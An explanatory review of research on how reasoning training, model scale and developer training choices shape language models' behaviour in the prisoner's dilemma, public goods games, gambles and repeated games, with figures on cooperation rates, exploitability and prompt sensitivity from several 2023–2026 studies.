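# How reasoning training and scale change the way language models play strategic games

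## What best response means and how language models are tested as players

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values the outcome of every combination of actions. The standard models assume that each player picks the action with the highest payoff, given what the others do, but people often choose differently. The models predict no cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which has a single round and so no chance to reward or punish anyone later. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites meta-analyses in which human subjects cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in this game.

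Language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now play the same games. In an early study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play against each other and against simple fixed strategies. The interest is partly practical, because companies have begun to let such models shop and negotiate for their customers, and partly theoretical. Classical theory predicts the play that results when every player maximises its own stated payoff and expects the others to do the same. Researchers disagree about whether language models get closer to that prediction as they grow larger, learn to reason at length, or gain access to programs that compute the answer.

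### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the following payoffs, with the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action or strategy with the highest expected payoff against what the other players are doing. Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Because defection is the best response whatever the other player does, it is called a dominant strategy.

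Defecting is the row player's best response even when the other player's choice is uncertain. If the row player cooperates with probability p and the other player with probability q, the row player's expected payoff is 1 + 2q − p. The row player controls only p, and raising it lowers the payoff, so the best p is zero. Gemini 3 Flash identified the game as a classic prisoner's dilemma and then produced this derivation, in a reply that Tewolde and colleagues reprint.

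A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so nobody can gain by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium here, because from mutual cooperation either player could get 3 points instead of 2 by defecting. Both players therefore end with 1 point when they could have had 2. A game is called a social dilemma when each player gains by defecting but all would do better if all cooperated.

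Exploitability measures how far a strategy departs from equilibrium. It is the amount a best-responding opponent can earn against the strategy beyond the equilibrium payoff, which is 1 in this game. The best response to unconditional cooperation is to defect, which earns 3, so unconditional cooperation has an exploitability of 2. Cooperating half the time has an exploitability of 1, and always defecting has an exploitability of 0. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) estimates exploitability from a model's actual choices by splitting its replies into two halves, using one half to pick the opponent's best action, and scoring that action on the other half. The split keeps chance patterns in the data from being mistaken for weaknesses.

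The case for defection assumes that a player's own choice carries no information about the other's. But two copies of the same model reading the same prompt will probably choose alike, so the realistic outcomes are 2 points each if they cooperate or 1 point each if they defect, and cooperation looks better. Under evidential decision theory, that correlation is a reason to cooperate, while under causal decision theory it is irrelevant unless one choice causes the other. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found that eight of nine models, all except the older GPT-4o, defected essentially every time in the plain one-shot game. The researchers then added a score for how similar the two players were. Six of the nine went from full defection at 0 per cent similarity to full cooperation at 100 per cent, while GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. So a model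 that cooperates with its own copy has not necessarily misread the payoffs.

### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of N players starts with an endowment e and contributes some amount c to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor α and divides it equally, whoever contributed:

payoff = e − c + α × (sum of all contributions) / N

The factor lies between 1 and N, so each contribution increases the total but returns less to the giver than they put in. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that the equilibrium is for everybody to contribute nothing.

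Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, use four players with 100 points each and a pot that doubles. A point in the pot becomes two, and two points split four ways return half a point to the giver. The giver is down half a point and the group as a whole is up one. Li and Shirado's players must contribute everything or nothing, which gives these payoffs:

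| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping the points earns a player 50 more than contributing them in every row, so it is the dominant strategy. Yet all four players earn 200 each if they all contribute, compared with 100 each if they all keep their points.

How much a player loses by contributing depends on the game's parameters. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use seven players and a factor of 1.6, so each contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the giver when all seven share one pool. Contribution levels from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

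### Three abilities that one answer can hide

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the dominant action, so it is also the best response to any opponent and the equilibrium strategy. A model that defects might be able to recognize a dominant action, work out a best response or find an equilibrium, or it might only be repeating a textbook answer. Researchers can use other games to test these abilities separately.

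A player can find a dominant action without predicting what the opponent will do, but best-responding to a particular opponent requires predicting their action and then choosing the best reply. One prompt in *Position* (2024) isolates the second step by stating that the other player will choose Option J and asking only which option is best in return.

Equilibrium play can also differ from the best response to a particular opponent. Tit-for-tat is a strategy that opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds of the dilemma above, constant defection against tit-for-tat earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 12. The best response is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 21. But if both players know the game has ten rounds, the only equilibrium outcome is defection throughout. Nobody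 can punish a defection in round ten, so both defect then. Play in round nine therefore can't influence round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. A model that plays the equilibrium against tit-for-tat therefore scores nine points fewer than one that plays the best response.

Matching pennies also shows how best response differs from equilibrium play. Each player picks heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so any predictable choice loses to an opponent who anticipates it. In the symmetric version, the equilibrium is a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with set probabilities, here 50% each. Against an opponent who always picks heads, a player following this strategy wins only half the time, while a best-responder wins every time.

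A model can also identify the right action and not play it. Tewolde and colleagues saw GPT-4o recognise that an action was dominant but still submit a randomised choice to "stay unpredictable". Unpredictability helps in matching pennies, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where one action is dominant.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, object to judging models only against equilibrium. They argue that this is a circular test of rationality, because equilibrium assumes perfectly rational players, and that it scores the outcome without examining the reasoning. They prefer to estimate how many steps of reasoning about the other player's behavior a model's choices imply. Their objection seems strongest for games with famous answers. It is weaker against exploitability, which measures how much a player could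 lose by departing from equilibrium, not just whether the player departed from it.

### Chat models and reasoning models

A chat model first learns from a very large body of text, then learns to give helpful answers, largely through human feedback. It normally starts answering immediately. A reasoning model gets further training, mostly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. It is rewarded for reaching the right answer, and it learns to write long reasoning before answering. This makes its responses slower. In Li and Shirado's games, GPT-4o took 1.85 seconds on average to respond, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 took 25.89 seconds.

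Reasoning models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, but a chat model can also do so if asked to think step by step. Jia and colleagues separate prompted from trained reasoning by making this request only of models without built-in reasoning. The distinction matters because a prompt affects only the response to it, while training changes the model's weights, the numbers it uses to produce every response.

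A reasoning-effort setting controls how much reasoning a model produces before answering, without changing its weights. Some developers offer named levels. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high. Others offer a budget, and Li and Shirado allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet 6,144 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning. Foster tested three models that can run with reasoning on or off under the same weights. This is about the cleanest comparison available, but it shows only the effect of writing out the reasoning, not the effect of reasoning training, because a model with reasoning switched off still behaves in ways it learned from that training.

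Comparing chat models with reasoning models may not isolate the effect of reasoning training. Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning off, and a Qwen model without reasoning training, defected in one-shot dilemmas much as the reasoning models did. They speculate that developers now train all their models, including those not labeled as reasoning models, on previously generated reasoning.

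Scale, meaning a model's size in parameters, is hard to isolate for a similar reason. A new release usually combines new data, a different size, more reasoning training and revised alignment methods, and the leading developers seldom publish the details. Li and Shirado, for example, have to assume that GPT-4o (May 2024) and o1 (December 2024) share the same foundations. The effects of size and release date can sometimes be partly separated. In Affonso's tests of repeated games, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. This comparison is rough because GPT-5.4 played only against fixed strategies, while the small models also played one another.

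### How an experiment runs

The researcher describes the game in text. Affonso's prompts, which follow a structure from Akata and colleagues, contain the rules and payoffs, a record of earlier rounds, and a request for a choice. Neutral letters such as J and F replace "cooperate" and "defect" so that the moral connotations of those words don't influence the choice. A script then extracts the letter from the model's reply.

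Then the researcher repeats the question in fresh conversations, where the model has no memory of its earlier answers, because a language model samples its words at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. The cooperation rate is the share of replies that choose the cooperative action. Li and Shirado collect 100 replies per condition, while Kundu and colleagues collect 10. Foster puts the margin of error at about nine percentage points for 120 replies and 4.5 for 480. Ten replies are enough for little more than telling a model that always defects from one that usually cooperates.

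Even neutral letters can still influence a model's choice, so Foster writes 12 versions of every prompt. These use three pairs of letters and vary which letter stands for which action and which action is listed first. In a version of matching pennies whose payoffs favour neither action, Gemma 4 with reasoning on chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as the row player. Each action was listed first in half the prompts, so the pooled rate was fifty-fifty. That is exactly the equilibrium mix, and the pooled rate alone would have been scored as perfect play even though the model was not randomising at all.

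### Design choices that move the result

**Whether the model has an objective.** Tewolde and colleagues instruct each model to maximise its total points. Foster, Li and Shirado, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the payoffs but don't state an aim. Without a stated aim, cooperation isn't clearly a mistake, because the model hasn't been told to care only about the points. Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma is the one above with every payoff multiplied by 100. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials of it, but only about half the time under Tewolde and colleagues' instruction. The instruction may explain the difference, but so may other changes to the prompt, since Tewolde and colleagues also asked for step-by-step reasoning and for probabilities instead of a single choice. Models don't always cooperate when no aim is stated. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, cooperated in only 3 of Li and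 Shirado's 100 trials.

Some prompts give the model more than an objective. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a system prompt that casts the model as a rational agent maximising its own payoff, and its description of the prisoner's dilemma names the equilibrium. The paper lists that as a confound. A model that defects under such a prompt could simply be complying with it.

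Multiplying every payoff by 100 may change how a language model plays, although in theory it shouldn't, because every comparison between actions stays the same. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tests five commercial models in a repeated dilemma at ten payoff scales. Changing only the scale shifted cooperation substantially, often in opposite directions for different models.

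Repeating a game lets players reward and punish each other, and when nobody knows which round is the last, cooperation can be an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues scaled average payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Across their four dilemmas, the models averaged 0.072 in a single round and 0.587 when each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another.

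A "one-shot" game doesn't always rule out future interaction. Foster tells the model that it will never meet the other participant again, but Li and Shirado's single-round prompts describe future interaction as uncertain, which leaves a model some reason to protect its reputation.

Studies differ in whether they tell players when the game will end. Affonso tells them at the outset that there will be ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the last round. An average over all ten rounds would hide most of that difference. Li and Shirado don't tell players the number of rounds in their repeated game, to avoid such last-round effects.

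Language models play a familiar game differently when it is presented as a story. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 490 prisoner's dilemmas as realistic stories. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. Across 15 models, both sides cooperated in 47 per cent of these stories. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium action about 91 per cent of the time. Besides hiding a famous game, the stories add moral stakes and bystanders who could get hurt, and a model might reasonably weigh those. In a narrower test, the researchers kept the stories and added the numerical payoffs. Across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst result for both sides, equilibrium choices rose by 7.7 percentage points and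 choices that maximise the joint payoff fell by 10.6 points.

Wording with no strategic content can outweigh all of this. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of GPT-5.2 the same strategic persona in two different phrasings and had them play ten rounds. Cooperation was 98.2 per cent under the plain phrasing and 23.0 per cent under the descriptive one. Changing how the game was framed shifted the same model's cooperation by at most 19.3 points, and changing its memory format shifted it by 6.2. Persona wording shifted DeepSeek-V3.2's cooperation by at most 7.7 points. A twenty-point gap between two models on a single prompt could therefore come from the prompt as easily as from how the models reason.

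## The view that better reasoners become classical players

Prompt wording changes the results a great deal, but according to one account of reasoning training, models will play more as classical game theory predicts as they get better at reasoning. The argument starts with dominant actions, which a player can find just by comparing payoffs correctly. If a model is trying to maximise its own points in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and still cooperates, it has either compared the payoffs incorrectly or chosen on some other basis. This leaves aside models that expect a copy of themselves to make the same choice.

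Reasoning training targets this kind of mistake. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation, the model writes several answers to the same problem and a program scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, so it reinforces careful comparison and weakens habits that lead to mistakes.

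The next step in the argument, which is less secure, is that the habit of calculating carries over from problems with a checkable answer to decisions without one, such as whether to take a gamble or trust a partner. Finally, users and companies choose among agents and presumably keep the ones that earn more, so competition should remove any models that still play generously after training. Some studies report that reasoning models cooperate less, as this argument predicts, though other explanations also fit.

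### Does the habit of calculating carry over?

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They trained it on economics questions, first to imitate 868 correct worked answers from a stronger model, then by reinforcement learning. The model never played a game during training. Afterwards it played ten games against itself, 20 times each, and the researchers counted how often play ended in a Nash equilibrium. The rate was 0.35 for a non-reasoning model of the same size, 0.59 for the reasoning model before its economics training, and 0.69 after it. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that rewarding correct final answers teaches a model to plan backwards and discard dominated moves, a bias they call an "equilibrium prior".

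But the economics questions included textbook game theory, so some of the transfer is from answering questions about games to playing them. The earlier jump, from 0.35 to 0.59, doesn't have that problem, but it came almost entirely from games where players take turns, in which the rate rose from 0.32 to 0.79. In games with simultaneous moves, like the prisoner's dilemma, it rose from 0.37 to 0.39.

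Results from mathematical training are also mixed. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained one base model on maths alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning raised the base model's average score on non-reasoning tasks, such as conversational question answering, from 45.7 to 53.2. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, lowered it from 45.7 to 21.1. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also found limited transfer after short supervised training, but a different result after longer training. None of these tasks involves choosing between payoffs, which is the behaviour the argument is about.

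### Gambles as a test of maximising

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, did ask for such choices. They gave 20 models pairs of gambles, which have no other player in them and so isolate the maximising part of classical behaviour. Six of the 20 were intermediate versions of one open family, Olmo 3, saved at different stages of training. The study used three basic pairs:

| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
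|---|---|---|
| 100 with probability 0.33 | 96 with probability 0.34 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 5,000 with probability 0.80 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 7 with probability 0.10 | 4 with probability 0.20 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair came in a version with gains and a version with losses. The researchers either stated the odds or showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn using those odds. They also varied the order of the options and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. Every model answered the resulting 324 questions ten times. The researchers also gave the same pairs of gambles to 360 people in the United States.

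Ge and colleagues measured how often each model chose a given option in each condition, then correlated those rates with the choices of a benchmark, an imaginary player who always takes the higher expected payoff. The models fell into two clusters. The large developers' reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations with the benchmark between 0.86 and 1. The models the study classes as conversational (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) all had correlations below 0.5. Models in the same cluster mostly correlated with each other at about 0.9, and models from different clusters at about 0.6 or less. The split remained when the prompt's opening line was reworded.

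People scored only 0.14 against the benchmark, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from it. The conversational models did not simply behave more like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched people most closely, at 0.42.

Somebody who dislikes risk can consistently prefer the sure 3,500, so that choice isn't irrational in itself. Changing one's choice because options A and B have swapped places is much harder to defend. The large developers' reasoning models hardly ever did this, but the order of the options strongly influenced the conversational models, which were also far more sensitive to whether the prompt described gains or losses. People behaved more like the reasoning models in both respects.

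Asking for one sentence of explanation brought most conversational models closer to the benchmark, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back. Ge and colleagues suggest that a model without mathematical training may just produce more words when asked for a mathematical explanation. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were stable under both requests, but two open reasoning models, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think, changed their choices considerably when they had to explain mathematically. The study didn't control whether the choice or the explanation came first, so some explanations may justify a choice already made.

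When shown payoff histories, all the large developers' models moved away from the benchmark, the reasoning models moderately and the conversational ones dramatically. Among open models, even the reasoning versions moved far from it. Sampling error could explain some of this. In the first pair of gambles, the expected values differ by 0.36, but the difference between two 20-payoff averages has a standard error of about 15, so a model that averaged the payoffs perfectly would often favour the gamble with the lower expected value.

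The best evidence about causes comes from comparing pairs of open models in the same family, one conversational and one trained for reasoning. Ge and colleagues fitted a formula in which a model chooses option A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much better A is by the model's own valuation and β is how reliably the model picks the better option. When β is near zero, the model chooses nearly at random. Ge and colleagues capped β at 1,000.

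| Model | Stated odds: gains | Stated odds: losses | Histories: gains | Histories: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 | 403 | 7 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 56 | 0.01 | 17 | 2.84 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 726 | 1,000 | 668 | 585 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 215 | 121 | 4.80 | 1.29 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 466 |

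The individual values are rough, but the pattern is clear when the odds are stated. Both conversational Qwen models chose almost at random between losses, while their reasoning counterparts were close to deterministic. When given histories instead, Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost most of that consistency. Larger models were generally closer to the benchmark. Even so, Qwen3-30B-Thinking was closer than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

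Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key factor. It is less clear which part of that training is responsible, and the Olmo results do not fit the argument from rewards well. When the odds were stated, Olmo-3-7B-Think already chose almost deterministically after supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for correct answers. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct started from that same fine-tuned version, so its later conversational training seems to have undone some of the effect. If imitating worked reasoning is enough to make a model maximise, that seems to conflict with Huan and colleagues' finding that imitation transfers badly.

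### From gambles to games

This is good evidence that reasoning models maximise consistently when they are given the odds and no other player is involved. They did this without being told to, since the questions listed payoffs and asked for a choice but set no goal. Strategic play also requires beliefs about the other player.

Suppose two hunters can each catch a hare alone, worth 3, or a stag together, worth 4 to each, and a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability q, hunting stag has an expected value of 4q, so it is the best response when q is above 3/4. A player who knows q is choosing between a risky prize and a sure one, as in Ge and colleagues' second pair. But in the game the player isn't told q, and can't find it by calculating expected values more carefully.

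That may be partly why Zhou and colleagues' gains were so uneven. In their stag hunt, economics training raised the equilibrium rate from 50 to 60 per cent. In the battle of the sexes, where two players want to meet but prefer different places, the rate rose from 10 to 20 per cent. That game has an equilibrium at each place, and players can't choose between them by calculation alone. With 20 runs per game, each of these gains is only two runs. In wait-go, another simultaneous game, the rate rose from 25 to 65 per cent, so missing beliefs can't be the whole explanation.

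The model's goal must also match the stated payoffs. A model might instead give the other player's points the same weight as its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, its payoff would then be 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 if exactly one player defects, and 2 for mutual defection. Cooperation would be its dominant action, and better reasoning would make it cooperate more reliably. Choices between gambles can't reveal this preference, because they affect nobody else.

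Researchers disagree about whether models have stable preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues found that as models grow, the value they place on a lottery gets closer to the average value of its outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar used a harder test. They took 100 statements from the earlier work, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a more desirable version less often than a less desirable one.

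Turning reasoning on raised the pass rate at all three model sizes: from 41.3 to 58.6 per cent for GPT-5.4, from 54.1 to 74.3 per cent for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent for Nano, the smallest. Larger models didn't reliably do better. The test is strict, since one dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. Even a model that passed every time could still give weight to the other player's points.

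### Rational value risk

A paper from June 2026 seems to contradict the picture of reasoning models as maximisers. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, argue that a model can have the right values and still fail to act on them. They measure the shortfall as follows:

rational value risk = expected utility of the ideal answer − expected utility of the model's answer

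For maths and code, a correct answer has utility 1, a wrong answer has utility 0, and the ideal answer is always correct, so the risk is the model's error rate. For conversation, a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer and awards 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Answers from a strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stand in for the ideal.

Nearly every model fell short on nearly every test. Qwen2.5-72B had a risk of 0.042 on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, but 0.885 on competition problems from MathArena, where GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 had risks of 0.510 and 0.431. Training helped unevenly. On GSM8K, the risk for Tülu-3-8B, an open model with published training stages, fell from 0.412 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.142 after training on preferences between answers, then only to 0.139 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Its risk on MathArena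 stayed at about 0.99 throughout.

Longer reasoning helped, but with diminishing returns. Allowing the finished Tülu model 256 tokens of reasoning on GSM8K cut its risk from 0.858 to 0.152, and allowing 2,048 tokens cut it to 0.123.

The figures for the strongest models depend heavily on the test settings. Qian and He list a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer for these runs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports a perfect score on the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, with reasoning effort at its maximum. AIME supplies half of the 60 MathArena problems, so a model that solved all the AIME problems would have a risk of at most 0.5, even if it missed all the rest. GPT-5.2's measured risk of 0.510 therefore can't be a fixed property of the model.

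The two findings don't really conflict. Ge and colleagues' gambles take a few multiplications, which the reasoning models can do and act on. On a hard competition problem, the model often can't find the answer that would maximise its utility. "Irrational" is too strong a word for this, especially since a model can do as well as its own weights allow and still score badly against Qian and He's ideal, which is the best that any setting of the weights could achieve.

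The measure also doesn't separate a model that can't find the best action from one that finds it but does something else, as GPT-4o did in replies that identified a dominant action and randomised anyway. The results still limit the argument from calculation. If accuracy falls as problems get harder, reasoning training should produce classical play first in small games with dominant actions, and much later in games whose equilibria take a lot of computation to find.

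### Selection by users and markets

Selection could in principle make agents selfish even when training does not, if customers drop the agents that earn less. Researchers have simulated this kind of competition, but evidence from real trade is scarcer. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. The agents closed 186 deals in the market whose deals the company honoured. In two parallel markets, each employee had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, which are large differences relative to the median price of $12.

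The stronger agents earned more, as the argument requires, but their users barely noticed. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, people rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results, which is not far from what chance would produce. Customers who can't tell which agent got them the better deal can't select for the stronger one, although a company tracking prices over thousands of deals probably could. Telling agents to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for those sellers' higher asking prices.

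Selecting for earnings can also favor players that depart from equilibrium play. In a market full of tit-for-tat players, cooperating until the last round earns more than constant defection, so customers who chose by earnings would keep the cooperator.

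## The view that a developer's training choices decide how a model plays

If cooperative agents can earn more than defectors, a company may have good reason to train its models to cooperate. A second view is that such training choices affect how models play more than reasoning ability does. If so, models from different developers should do about equally well in games that test competence but differ in games that test willingness to cooperate.

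On this view, developers first train their models on vast amounts of text that include much the same mathematics, economics and game theory, so the models should pick up similar strategic skills. Each developer then uses its own human feedback and rules to train its models how to behave. Anthropic, for example, has Claude criticise and revise its answers against written principles, a method called constitutional AI. This later training can change what a model tries to achieve without changing how well it calculates, so a model could work out that defecting has a higher payoff and still cooperate.

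If a developer's training choices decide how a model plays, models from the same developer should play alike, at least while its methods stay the same, and cooperation could rise or fall between releases. If better reasoning produces classical play instead, newer models from every developer should cooperate less in dilemmas with a known end.

### Affonso's 25 models

In April 2026, Affonso reported on 826,990 decisions that 25 models from seven developers made in 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds. Sixteen models, mostly small and cheap, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials per pairing. Nine larger and more expensive frontier models played only the fixed strategies, once each, because their trials cost 10 to 30 times as much.

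| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Strategic depth | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Cooperation | 0.015 | 0.715 | about 0.5 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Affonso gives it for coordination and strategic depth, and the value for cooperation can be calculated from the 25 rates in the supplement.

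Coordination is the share of rounds in games such as the stag hunt in which the players' choices match. Strategic depth covers five games, including a contest in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A naive player guesses 50. The best response to a crowd of naive players is about 33, the best response to a crowd guessing 33 is 22, and the equilibrium is 0. Affonso converts a guess g into a number of reasoning steps with log(g/50) / log(2/3), so a guess of 22 counts as two steps.

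Cooperation is the share of cooperative choices across ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. It ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes a separate study from King's College London and Oxford, in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also behaved clearly differently over more than 30,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

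Similar scores on coordination and strategic depth don't show that all 25 models are equally good strategists. Two players choosing at random between two options match half the time, so coordination scores have less room to vary than cooperation rates. The coordination category also includes matching pennies, where one player wants the choices to differ, so a high rate of matching isn't a sign of skill. One of the strategic-depth games has the wrong benchmark. Each player requests between 11 and 20 dollars, and the lower request wins. Affonso lists the equilibrium as 15 each, but at 15 either player gains by asking for 14, and the undercutting stops only at 11. Cooperation still varies much more than coordination, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points compared with four or five.

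### Changes from one release to the next

Affonso emphasises that cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent to 1.5 per cent among OpenAI's models but rose from 8.3 per cent to 56.8 per cent among Google's. These trends are less clear when the models are grouped by product line.

| Product line | Cooperation rate by release, oldest first (per cent) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3, GPT-4.1 38.5, GPT-5 6.3 |
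| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1, GPT-5 1.5 |
| OpenAI, full-size | GPT-4.1 53.7, GPT-5.3 23.0, GPT-5.4 48.4 |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3, Gemini 2.5 28.5, Gemini 3 56.8 |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2, Gemini 3.1 35.7 |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0, Claude 4.6 70.9 |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4, Claude 4.6 71.5 |

The fall in cooperation to 1.5 per cent among OpenAI's models comes from comparing a Mini model with a smaller Nano model. Within the Mini line, cooperation still fell about eightfold, compared with 33-fold. The full-size models don't share this drop, since GPT-5.4 was back near the level of GPT-4.1. In *LLMs play prisoner's dilemma*, a benchmark of more than 100 models posted on the forum LessWrong, larger models within a series also defected less. Size can't be the whole explanation, because releases of the same size in one open model family can have either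 high or low cooperation rates.

Google's Flash models give the cleaner trend because they all belong to one product line. They became more cooperative as they became more capable, which counts against the expectation that better reasoners defect. The rise in cooperation did not continue into Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose 95 per cent confidence interval of 25.6 to 45.9 lies entirely below Gemini 3 Pro's.

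These swings fit the idea that training choices matter, but they fit less well with the idea that a developer's models behave consistently from one release to the next. If a company changes its methods with every release, training could fully determine how much a model cooperates, and the company's name would still predict very little. Of the three developers with several models in the study, only Anthropic looks steady, but its frontier models span just two generations.

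### Backward induction and the last round

The argument for defecting throughout a ten-round prisoner's dilemma starts with the last round and works back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. The argument is weaker for earlier rounds because it depends on more assumptions about the opponent. Defecting in round ten is the best choice whatever the opponent does, but defecting in round nine is right only if the opponent will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine. The case for defecting in round one requires each player to trust the other to reason all the way back from round ten. A player who thinks the opponent might be using tit-for-tat has a good reason to cooperate until near the end. Affonso cites a 1982 paper by the economist David Kreps and colleagues, in which players build a reputation for cooperating and exploit it at the end.

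Affonso found three patterns:

- **Cooperation to the end.** Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated between 56 and 59 per cent of the time in round ten. People usually manage 10 to 20 per cent.
- **Defection at the end.** Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in round one, 54.1 per cent in round nine and never in round ten.
- **Defection throughout.** GPT-5 Nano never exceeded 2.7 per cent in any round.

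In Affonso's standard version of the dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player scores 30 points by always cooperating, 32 by defecting only in the last round, and 14 by always defecting, which is the equilibrium strategy. Always cooperating scores 2 points less than the best response, and always defecting scores 18 less. GPT-5 Nano comes closest to the classical prediction of constant defection and would do worst by far against tit-for-tat.

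Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation in itself, noting that their written reasoning mentions fairness even in the last round, but concedes that they may simply not be applying backward induction. The round-by-round figures are compatible with the second explanation. Opus 4.6 cooperated 55.6 per cent of the time in round nine and 56.9 per cent in round ten, so the approaching end made no visible difference. Over the whole game, it cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5 per cent after an opponent defected. The round-ten figure probably averages its play against opponents it was still rewarding and opponents it was still punishing.

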